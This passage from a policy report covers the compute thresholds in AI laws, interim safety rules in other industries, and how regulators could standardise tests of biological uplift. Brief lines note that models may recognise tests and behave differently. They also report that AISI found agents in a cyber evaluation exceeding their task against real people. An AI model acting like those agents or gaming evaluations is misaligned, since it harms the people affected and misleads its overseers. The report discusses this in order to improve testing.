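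California's review clause also favours these qualities, along with simplicity, and it would be hard to design a capability test that has any of them. The criteria therefore make the Department of Technology less likely to recommend a different kind of measure, though it may well recommend a different number.

How well a rough number works as a first filter depends on what happens after it. Under the 2023 order, a company with a harmless model above 10²⁶ operations had to file some reports. In the EU, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. California's SB 53 has no second stage, so the threshold is its only filter for models. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the law, however dangerous it is, until the legislature changes the definition.

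### Company practice as a default

Lawmakers have copied companies as well as each other. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a framework Anthropic proposed to legislators. It found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

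All nine documents call for a safety framework, some form of publication of that framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Leading developers were already doing many of these things. Provisions that went further often disappeared. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. Mandatory outside evaluation was added to the California and New York bills but was removed before they became law.

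A legislature with little technical expertise has good reason to copy measures it knows are feasible, so the overlap between the laws and company practice does not show that companies wrote the laws. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other. Three enacted state laws are a small sample, and Illinois breaks the pattern by requiring annual audits. Every document except Anthropic's proposal includes security measures, so lawmakers did not simply copy what that company offered. But CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. A law that mirrors existing practice changes little at first, and its main effect is to make it harder for companies to quietly abandon that practice later.

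The text of SB 53 also relies on future industry practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices," among other things. If the large developers agree on a weak test, each can cite that agreement in its framework.

#### How custom becomes the legal test

In American negligence cases, courts can use common industry practice to help judge whether a defendant took reasonable care, though such evidence is usually not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats were towing barges that sank in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews, already at sea, missed warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand of a federal appeals court still ruled against the owner, reasoning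 that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A plaintiff who relies on that case has to show that a better precaution was available and worth its cost. That was easy to show for a cheap radio, but it would be much harder for a way of monitoring AI agents that no company has tried. Without that evidence, a court is likely to judge the defendant by what everyone else was doing.

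Curl makes a similar argument about SB 243, a California law that requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" against producing sexual material for minors. If most companies use the same kind of filter, it will be hard to persuade a judge that the law requires more, especially if a company can argue that doing more would raise costs or worsen performance. Companies that know this have less incentive to do better. Curl recommends that the state office responsible for the law publish guidance on acceptable error rates, so that courts have something besides common industry practice to consult.

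SB 53 does not impose a general duty of reasonable care, so industry custom affects it less directly. Custom could matter more in lawsuits after an accident. OpenAI has already responded publicly to California's suit over the Hugging Face attack by saying that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, which resembles an argument from custom.

#### Providers as authors of their own standards

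*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, explains how a company's documents can acquire authority before any court sees them. A provider that has to certify or document its system before technical standards exist writes down what it thinks the law's general words require. Its documentation becomes the working meaning of the law, so providers end up setting the standards for judging their own systems. The first judge or regulator to consider the question may have nothing else to refer to.

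Most of the article's examples concern software for decisions such as hiring or welfare, and one shows how long an early specification can last. American law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial or sexual disparities. In 1978, federal agencies specified how to measure those disparities, with paper-and-pencil aptitude tests in mind. Neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so employers still work within the 1978 guidelines and fill the gaps themselves.

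Just Security proposes judging a rule by whether a regulator can use it to compare a company with something other than the company's own choices. The EU code's security measures pass because they describe the attackers a company must withstand. SB 53's framework duty mostly fails. Companies' documents may become precedents more slowly for frontier models than for hiring software, because fewer disputes reach a court. The article also concedes that providers risk having a court or regulator reject what they have written.

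### If the largest developers coordinate

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The proposed "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

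Such a body could solve the coordination problem in the five-developer example. If three developers moved together, each would get 21, more than the 20 they get now. The other two would follow because they would get only 14 by staying behind.

The founders could also use the same power to impose a method that suits only them. Suppose the new method is worth 15 to the three founders but 8 to the other two, perhaps because it requires equipment that only the founders own. The founders would still move, and the other two would again follow, since 18 is better than 14, but those two would end up worse off than at the start. An industry body would also make common practice more uniform, and a court would find it harder to call a company careless if it had followed the body's standard.

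### What has stuck and what has not

Companies' own frameworks have changed too often to be locked in. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all replaced theirs or announced a rewrite in 2026. A company can change its thresholds on its own, and it gains little from using the same ones as its competitors, so Arthur's mechanism hardly applies. It can also weaken its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

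Lawmakers have changed some early numbers. CSIS reports that the state bills originally counted an incident as catastrophic at 100 deaths. The final text of SB 53 lowered this to 50, and New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill copied it. The old number was easy to replace while the bills were still under negotiation. The $1 billion damage figure stayed the same. New York dropped its training-cost test, and the shutdown requirement has not returned.

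The 10²⁶ threshold has persisted in state law but not in federal policy. The developer-written safety framework is more entrenched, since it appears in all nine documents CSIS compared. The EU's code of practice may become entrenched too. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the code first. Officials may learn a lot from the delay, but companies will spend it building their procedures around the code, so any standard that departs from it will be more expensive to adopt.

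It is harder to show that these defaults do the kind of harm that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. The clearest evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold would be a dangerous model that escaped regulation by falling below it, and no such case is publicly known. The case against developer-written frameworks is stronger because better practices already exist. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had promised governance measures, such as internal audits, that most others lacked. But a developer can appoint an auditor regardless of what its competitors do, so its failure to appoint one is not a coordination problem. A common date would help developers that want to switch but are waiting for each other. Developers that want to avoid the expense will change only if a law or a customer requires it.

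## What became of interim safety rules in other industries

American regulators have several times written safety rules before the science was ready. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) borrowed hundreds of limits on chemicals in workplace air, and most of them still apply. The same year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim criteria for emergency reactor cooling, and it replaced them within three years. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, and in January 2013 two of those batteries failed within nine days of each other.

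### Workplace chemicals

When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, nobody knew what most industrial chemicals did to workers who breathed small amounts throughout their careers. The Act gave OSHA two years to adopt existing standards without a hearing or public comment. As OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) recounts, the agency took about 400 limits from a 1968 list by a private association of workplace-health specialists, and about 25 more from a standards body. These limits mainly addressed the immediate effects of exposure. Congress wanted OSHA to ensure that they were "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew.

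Employers tended to treat exposure below the limits as safe. According to *Occupational exposure to asbestos in the steel industry (1972–2006)*, specialists generally believed that exposure below either OSHA's limit or the private association's was unlikely to pose an unacceptable risk to workers. Some companies did more than the law required. When OSHA studied seven chemicals in the 1990s, it found that exposure to some of them had fallen substantially and that industry had voluntarily introduced controls.

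#### The attempt to change hundreds of limits at once

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, about 1.4 a year. At that rate it would have needed about 300 years to get through the 428 substances it wanted to review. So it put them all into one rule, published in January 1989. The rule lowered 212 limits and created 164 new ones, and OSHA estimated it would prevent 683 deaths a year.

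Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had moved too fast on too little evidence, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued because it thought the limits were too weak. The challengers disputed only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 428. OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits in March 1993. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate" in Multinational Monitor (1992) and said the court should have left the undisputed limits in force.

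In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, the court let OSHA cover many substances in one rule but held that each limit must be able to "stand independently". For each substance, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that every affected industry had the technology to comply and could afford to do so.

For example, OSHA's cost analysis was inadequate for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. Within the "personal services" sector, only dry cleaners would have had to pay for the new limit, but OSHA compared their costs with the sales and profits of the whole sector, including barbers and funeral homes. It did not analyse the costs for factories that used the solvent to degrease metal.

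OSHA had needed none of this evidence to adopt the 1971 limits, which it had borrowed without a hearing. The law therefore kept those limits in place and blocked replacements that the agency had at least tried to justify. The judges accepted that OSHA probably could not analyse 428 substances in detail in the time it had set itself, but they said only Congress could authorise a shortcut, which it has not done.

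OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much shorter list. It picked 60 substances, narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, and spent several years analysing the risks and costs. It then dropped the project, partly because fully assessing the remaining substances would have taken too many staff and too much money.

#### How many of the original limits remain

About 430 to 450 of the old limits survived, depending on the counting method. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that carried out the court's decision, lists 212 limits that OSHA had tried to lower, one it had tried to raise, 51 it had reviewed and left alone, and 168 it had not reviewed, for a total of 432. OSHA (2014) announced that it had not updated 95% of its limits since 1971. It had limits for about 470 substances at the time, so about 446 were unchanged. OSHA has since tightened its limits for silica and beryllium, which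 barely changes the total.

OSHA itself considers many of its old exposure limits too weak. In ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*, David Michaels, then head of the agency, said that many workers were exposed to levels that were "legal, but not safe". OSHA still enforces the old limits, but it also publishes newer ones and invites employers to adopt them voluntarily.

States that run their own workplace-safety programmes can set stricter limits. California proposes to cut its limit for the solvent trichloroethylene from 25 parts per million to 0.24, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). The state's standards board estimates that exposure at the present limit over a full career causes 106 cancers per 1,000 workers. California can revise its limits one at a time, but it took 38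 years to propose changing this one, which it set in 1988.

### Reactor emergency cooling

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water around the fuel escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. An emergency system must flood the core with water before the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, becomes brittle and shatters.

In 1971 nobody had tested an emergency cooling system in a full-size reactor. In small-scale experiments for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The results raised doubts, but they did not show what would happen in a real accident because the equipment did not closely resemble a commercial reactor.

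In February 1971, the AEC had adopted an open-ended duty for reactors to have "abundant emergency core cooling". On 29 June it added four interim criteria, which took effect at once (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). One limited the temperature of the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C). A company could not stage an accident to prove that its reactor met the limit, so it had to calculate the temperature using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Utilities could get a licence if the result was below the limit, which left them less room for interpretation than the word "abundant".

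#### From interim to final criteria

The AEC began to revise the criteria almost immediately, and by December 1971 its advisers were reviewing amendments (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1972). Public hearings opened in January 1972. Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, questioned AEC staff and researchers from government laboratories, some of whom doubted that the criteria were strict enough.

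The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973 and published it on 4 January 1974. The rule lowered the temperature limit by 100°F, to 2,200°F (1,204°C). AEC staff said they based this change on experiments that showed when the cladding becomes brittle. Brittleness depends on how much oxygen the metal absorbs, and therefore on how long it stays hot as well as on its highest temperature, so the final rule also limited oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness.

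#### Why the pessimistic calculations lasted until 1988

The 1974 rule also set the assumptions behind the calculations. A company had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that radioactive decay produced 20% more heat than a draft industry standard predicted. Together these two assumptions raised the calculated decay heat by about 22% (1.02 × 1.20 ≈ 1.22). The rule required other pessimistic assumptions too.

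Engineers can safely use a realistic calculation only if they know how large its error might be, and finding that out required better experiments. The government's Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho, a small reactor built to simulate such accidents, did not run its first test with a nuclear core until December 1978. Before such results were available, the AEC and then the NRC had little basis for choosing a smaller margin.

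There was also little pressure to replace the assumptions quickly. They erred on the side of safety, so keeping them endangered nobody, and the cost fell on utilities that had to run some reactors at lower power. Utilities also held licences based on the approved calculations, which probably made some reluctant to reopen a dispute that had taken two years to settle.

In September 1988, the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* allowed companies to use realistic models if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Companies could also keep using the old method, which made the change easier because none had to replace a calculation that already worked for it. The acceptance criteria were still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems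 for light-water nuclear power reactors*.

Some choices from the early experiments have also lasted. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* found that later tests on heavily used fuel reused a heating rate of 5°C per second from early studies of brittleness. That rate does not match the conditions of an actual accident, so the results may not apply to every accident they are meant to cover.

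### The Boeing 787 battery

The FAA's ordinary battery rules did not adequately cover large lithium-ion batteries. When an aircraft has a new feature of this kind, the FAA can write special conditions for that design alone. In 2007 it issued nine for the 787's batteries. One required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", as a letter from the NTSB records. (The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aircraft accidents.)

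The conditions specified what the battery must not do but not how to test it. Boeing proposed the tests and the FAA approved them. Read literally, the temperature condition would rule out runaway heating in even one cell, but Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had counted only failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire. Because the FAA shared this narrow reading, nobody in the approval process had a reason to object.

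#### What the tests missed

The main uncertainty was what would happen if a cell short-circuited internally. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into a cell to imitate this. The cell vented without catching fire, and the failure did not spread to its neighbours. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a real short circuit would also be limited to one cell, but the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) found that the assessment did not explain or justify this assumption.

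On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after all the passengers and crew had left. One of the eight cells in a battery on the plane had short-circuited internally and overheated, and the failure had spread to the rest, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014). Nine days later, a battery failure forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the US 787 fleet.

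Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The two failures occurred before the worldwide fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied at most 0.01 failures in that time. Two failures are too few to establish the true rate, but they are about 200 times as many as Boeing's estimate implied.

#### The standard that came too late

In March 2008 the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-311, a detailed standard for testing rechargeable lithium batteries. The FAA did not require the 787's original battery to meet it. The agency settles which rules apply to an aircraft early in the approval process, and later standards do not automatically replace them. The 787 did not carry passengers until 2011, so Boeing or the FAA had more than three years to compare the battery with the new standard.

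Boeing used DO-311 to test the 787's redesigned battery in 2013. The redesign added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The FAA let the 787 fly again that April.

Applying DO-311, the 2008 standard, earlier might not have prevented the fires. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB was still asking the FAA in 2014 to develop a test that could show whether a battery was safe after an internal short circuit, which suggests that the 2008 standard lacked an adequate one. RTCA's 2017 revision includes a test of whether a battery can contain runaway heating.

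### Why the outcomes differed

These three American cases were chosen because their histories are well documented, so they can suggest explanations but cannot show how often interim rules go wrong.

| | Workplace chemicals | Reactor cooling | 787 battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cost of revision | Very high, because OSHA must justify each limit for each industry | High, but one proceeding covered all the criteria | Low for a new design, higher once the FAA had agreed the rules for an aircraft |
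| Quality of testing | Some chemicals had good studies, others almost none | Poor at first, with large safety margins until better tests arrived | One favourable test supported a critical assumption |
| Outside challenge | Lawsuits removed the new limits | Hearings led to stricter criteria | Outsiders could comment on the conditions but did not choose the tests |
| Products and workplaces already approved | The 1989 rule gave employers about four years to install controls | Plants kept operating | Aircraft kept flying until the batteries failed |

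#### The cost of changing the rule

OSHA's limits lasted partly because they were much easier to adopt than to replace. A lack of evidence was a much smaller reason, since by 1989 OSHA had better evidence for many of its new limits than it had needed to adopt the old ones. The AEC faced long and hostile hearings, but afterward it could replace its interim criteria with a single decision.

California's compute threshold poses a milder version of OSHA's problem. The legislature must pass another law to change the threshold, but unlike OSHA, it doesn't have to prove that the new number is justified.

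#### What happens when somebody sues

Outside challenge helped in the reactor case and did harm in the chemicals case, mainly because of its timing and what happened if the challengers won. Opponents of the reactor criteria could question the AEC's experts before the final rule existed, and the AEC could use what this revealed to improve the rule. OSHA's opponents went to court after its rule was finished. When the judges rejected the rule, the 1971 limits automatically returned, so a union that had sued for stricter limits ended up with weaker ones than the rule had set.

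The same could happen to an AI rule. If a court struck down a regulator's new pass mark for biological uplift, developers would probably go back to setting their own. A campaign group that thought the pass mark too lax would therefore have to consider whether suing might make things worse.

#### How regulators handled weak tests

The AEC knew that its evidence was poor and made companies add a large margin for error. Boeing and the FAA also had little evidence about internal short circuits, but they treated one reassuring test as conclusive. A safety margin would not have fully replaced a better test, but an explicit assumption that the failure might spread would have led Boeing to contain it, as it did in the redesign.

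Frontier developers face the same choice when their capability tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

#### Products already in use

Regulators were reluctant to act on new doubts about products they had already approved. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the campaign group Friends of the Earth sued the AEC to shut down 20 nuclear plants it had licensed under the interim criteria, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973). In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut the plants or reduce their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). By then the stricter final criteria had been in force for more than a year.

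The FAA required changes to the 787 only after the fires. Both agencies had a practical reason to hesitate, because closing a power station or grounding an aircraft is expensive and the danger was uncertain. But this hesitation means products approved under a placeholder rule can stay in use long after experts start to doubt the rule.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. Trichloroethylene is the same molecule it was in 1971, so its old limit became outdated only because scientists learned more about it. A limit on AI can also become outdated because the models change, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. The AEC's two and a half years look quick for a nuclear rule but would be slow for AI, since developers launched four frontier models during a single biology trial.

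This also makes safety margins less durable. The AEC's heat assumptions stayed pessimistic for 14 years because the physics of decay did not change. A margin meant to cover six months of AI progress may last only three months if progress is faster than expected.

The older hazards are also much easier to define. The two sides in the reactor hearings disagreed about how hot the cladding would get, but both could measure temperature and agreed that hotter was worse. AI has no comparable unit for biological uplift, and is even further from having one for a model's tendency to escape human control. Stricter limits on AI are also not always safer, because they can hamper cyber defenders.

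Unlike a battery or a chemical, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and criminals may search for whatever weakness the testers missed. Even a test that represented real conditions perfectly at release could therefore become misleading once attackers found a new technique.

AI should be easier to regulate in one respect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every customer within days, whereas Boeing had to change the batteries on each aircraft. This weakens the usual excuse for exempting approved products from new rules, except for open models, which their developers cannot recall.

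## How regulators can replace placeholders with technical standards

To replace a placeholder requirement, a regulator needs a test that competent laboratories can repeat, a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and a legal procedure for putting both into force. Scientists can supply the test, but the limit is a political decision because it depends on how much danger people will accept in return for a model's benefits.

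The work has seven steps:

1. Collect results in a form that allows comparison.
2. Show that the test is repeatable and predicts the harm of concern.
3. Set the pass mark.
4. Decide who may run the test.
5. Give notice and set a start date.
6. Decide how to treat models that are already on the market.
7. Set the date of the next review.

Biological uplift for novices is the easiest risk to follow through these steps, because it is the closest to having a technical standard.

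### From a named danger to a working standard

#### Comparable results

Developers test biological uplift with different participants, tasks and baselines. A regulator could require every developer to report the same basic facts without first deciding how much uplift is too much. The facts would include who took part, what each group could use, which safeguards were off, and how many people finished each task.

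The raw counts matter because a ratio alone can mislead. Suppose two developers each report that their model raised novices' success 1.5-fold. The first found 3 successes among 50 people with the model and 2 among 50 without it. The second found 300 and 200 successes in groups of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 8.6 for the first developer and from about 1.3 to 1.8 for the second, so only the second has learned much about its model's effect.

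Work on transparency standards could start soon. Khan (2026) calls transparency the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, because company reports, SB 53 and the EU code already provide templates. Her paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyzes the proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Lawmakers would still have to specify what developers must disclose, when they must disclose it and who settles disputes over redactions. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy so that a regulator can check what they left out of the public version.

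*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help with the first draft. It offers a snapshot of how developers test for dangerous capabilities, which is useful for designing a reporting form but does not show that their practices are good.

#### A test that repeats and predicts

The next step is for two laboratories to test the same model and compare their results. The results will differ if the instructions leave room for judgment. In the largest laboratory trial so far, the number of participants judged to have made a workable choice at one planning step fell by roughly half after a later check of their notebooks. A standard would therefore have to specify what evidence scorers use as well as what participants do.

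The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose the rule requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to fall below a doubling of the success rate. If *p* is the success rate without AI and the model gives no real help, a trial with an 80% chance of showing this needs roughly

*n* = 32.7 × (1 − *p*)/*p*

people in each of its two groups. When 20% of unaided novices succeed, *n* is about 130. When only 5% succeed, it is about 620. At the cost per participant of the mid-2025 trial, about $12,400, the two trials would cost around $3.2 million and $15.4 million.

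A standards body has good reason to choose tasks that a fair number of unaided novices can finish. But the easier the task, the less it shows about whether someone could complete a harder one. The body could include several tasks of increasing difficulty and use the easier ones for the main statistical comparison.

Predicting harm is harder than repeating a result, because nobody can ethically test whether a novice would carry out a real attack. Researchers can instead test parts of the argument, such as whether a cheap computer benchmark predicts the results of laboratory trials. Experts mostly have to judge whether work on a harmless virus predicts success with a dangerous one, and whether a person who can make a pathogen could also obtain the materials and release it.

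METR's proposal to run two large trials a year would help test the benchmark. If each trial covered three models, researchers would have six pairs of benchmark and laboratory results after a year. That might be enough to show whether the benchmark is useless, but it would be too few to estimate uplift precisely from benchmark scores.

#### The pass mark

Once researchers have estimated how uplift changes the risk of an attack, someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, assigns that decision to "Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The first of the ten gaps it lists in Britain's framework for AI safety is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

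An invented example shows how a government could turn such a decision into a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift would double the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Suppose that likelihood is now 1% a year, so that a fivefold uplift would add one percentage point, and suppose the added risk rises in a straight line from no uplift (a ratio of 1) to fivefold. If the government accepts an added risk of *a* percentage points, and scientists estimate that a fivefold uplift adds *b* points, the highest acceptable uplift is

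1 + 4 × *a*/*b*.

| Added risk the government accepts (*a*) | Scientists' estimate for a fivefold uplift (*b*) | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 point | 1.8-fold |
| 0.2 points | 2 points | 1.4-fold |
| 0.4 points | 1 point | 2.6-fold |

The pass mark depends on a scientific estimate and on how much risk the government will tolerate, and either can change it alone. It falls from 1.8 to 1.4 when scientists revise their estimate, and rises to 2.6 when the government becomes more tolerant. If the regulator publishes only the pass mark, nobody can tell which input changed. Publishing both inputs lets biologists dispute the estimate and voters dispute the government's risk tolerance.

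Real estimates would be much less certain than this, and the relationship might not be a straight line. A regulator could allow for that by using the most pessimistic plausible value of *b*. But it should not leave the choice of *a* to a technical committee, because deciding what "acceptable" means is a political choice, and few people outside the committee would know that engineers had made it.

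#### Who may test

An organisation testing a model for biological risks needs the model without its usual filters, a supervised laboratory and scorers who do not know which participants used AI. It also needs a legal right to access the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so a developer with a worrying model could decline to share it.

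Even expert testers can cause harm. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had exceeded what their task allowed by taking sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of the work. A standard would therefore need to include security rules for testers as well as instructions for the test.

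Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the US government do all the testing at first. Once enough qualified private firms exist for a particular risk, the developer would also hire one of them. In the final phase, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another. The government would accredit firms separately for each risk, so a firm accredited for cyber tests could not automatically run biological ones.

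Under this plan, private firms could check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is adequate. That division suits biological uplift because a private laboratory can measure whether a model raises success 1.7-fold, but a public official has to answer for setting the limit at 1.8.

#### Notice, existing models and the next review

The notice period has to be long enough for developers to run the test. The mid-2025 trial took four people more than a year, so nobody could comply if a regulator required a similar trial within six months. The regulator could instead require a quick benchmark after six months and laboratory results later.

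A regulator could also organise one trial for several developers. Testing four models in separate trials, each with an aided and an unaided group of 130 people, would require 1,040 participants. A single trial in which all four models shared one unaided group would require 650. But an unusually strong or weak unaided group would then distort the result for every model.

Giving developers long notice of a standard could lead them to rush out models before it takes effect. The regulator can prevent this by applying the standard to every model still offered after a later deadline, regardless of its release date. It would make sense to test the most capable models first. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator could require stronger filters on biological content until the test results arrive.

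That would not work for open models, which developers cannot recall. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for such "irreversible release" as a separate gap. A regulator could require open models to pass with a larger margin before release, for instance by lowering the limit from 1.8-fold to 1.4-fold. It can do little about open models already released, except warn users and strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

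The standard should also set a date for its own review and list events that would bring it forward. For biological uplift, these might be a benchmark on which most new models get nearly full marks, a laboratory result that the benchmark failed to predict, or an attempted attack in which AI helped. If the scientists revised their estimate of *b*, the regulator would recalculate the pass mark, but changing *a* would require a political decision.

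### Who is writing standards, and how far they have got

International standards bodies have already published general standards on managing AI risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that these are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and change too slowly to keep up with it. Company safety frameworks cover the risks specific to frontier AI better but are less systematic. The comparison recommends combining the two, but the result would still lack an agreed pass mark because neither provides one.

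#### Europe

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards, write the AI Act's harmonised standards through a joint committee. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the 2025 deadline. That October they adopted a faster procedure, and their draft standard on quality management went out for public comment.

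These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, not frontier models. Some may still be useful to a frontier developer, since procedures for keeping records or correcting faults depend little on the product. But the Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models while it tries out the code of practice, so no European standard for measuring biological uplift is on the way.

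#### The United States and Britain

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set up CAISI in June 2025, he made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and told it to develop guidelines and voluntary standards. It had no power to approve or block a model. In June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress to make the centre permanent and give it clear legal authority.

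It has also become less clear who controls the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Lutnick had invited those directors to help manage the centre six months earlier. The move could give the centre's experts more influence over decisions about particular models, but it could also take them away from the slower work of writing standards that anyone can use.

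The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more definite programme. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it commits to working with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". It argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing it, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so companies will be free to ignore the practices.

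A bigger problem is that there may be no good practice to write into a standard yet. AISI said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A standard for running tests can still be valuable because it shows more reliably when a safeguard fails, but it would be premature for a standard to certify that a safeguard is sufficient.

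#### The international network

AISI and its foreign counterparts also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although many of the leading open models are Chinese.

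The guidance is not binding, but it could make results easier to compare and tests easier to repeat. If the American and European members tested biological uplift the same way, a developer could run one trial and send the results to both. The two governments could still set different pass marks.

#### The companies' own body

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

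The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to reports that Stan summarises. Nobody has said how it would enforce them. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not get enough support within the Trump administration.

The AI companies based their plan on FINRA, the brokerage regulator, but their body would lack the oversight FINRA has. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, which is also a private body, and has to approve most of its rules. If the AI companies' body chose a weak test for biological uplift, no public agency could reject it.

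### Using developers' expertise without letting them set the limit

Developers know things about their models that governments cannot easily find out alone, such as which instructions bring out a model's best performance, what data it was trained on and which safeguards users have already defeated. Regulators who wrote a standard without this knowledge would probably underestimate what the model could do.

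The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Khan argues that the most lasting influence over a neutral law comes from writing the measurements behind it, because "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of better AI.) OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI write these measurements, but in collaboration with developers and using data they supply.

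The same could happen with biological uplift. If a law limited uplift to 1.8-fold, the committee that wrote the test could undermine the limit without changing the law, by comparing each new model with the best one already on sale instead of with a fixed baseline.

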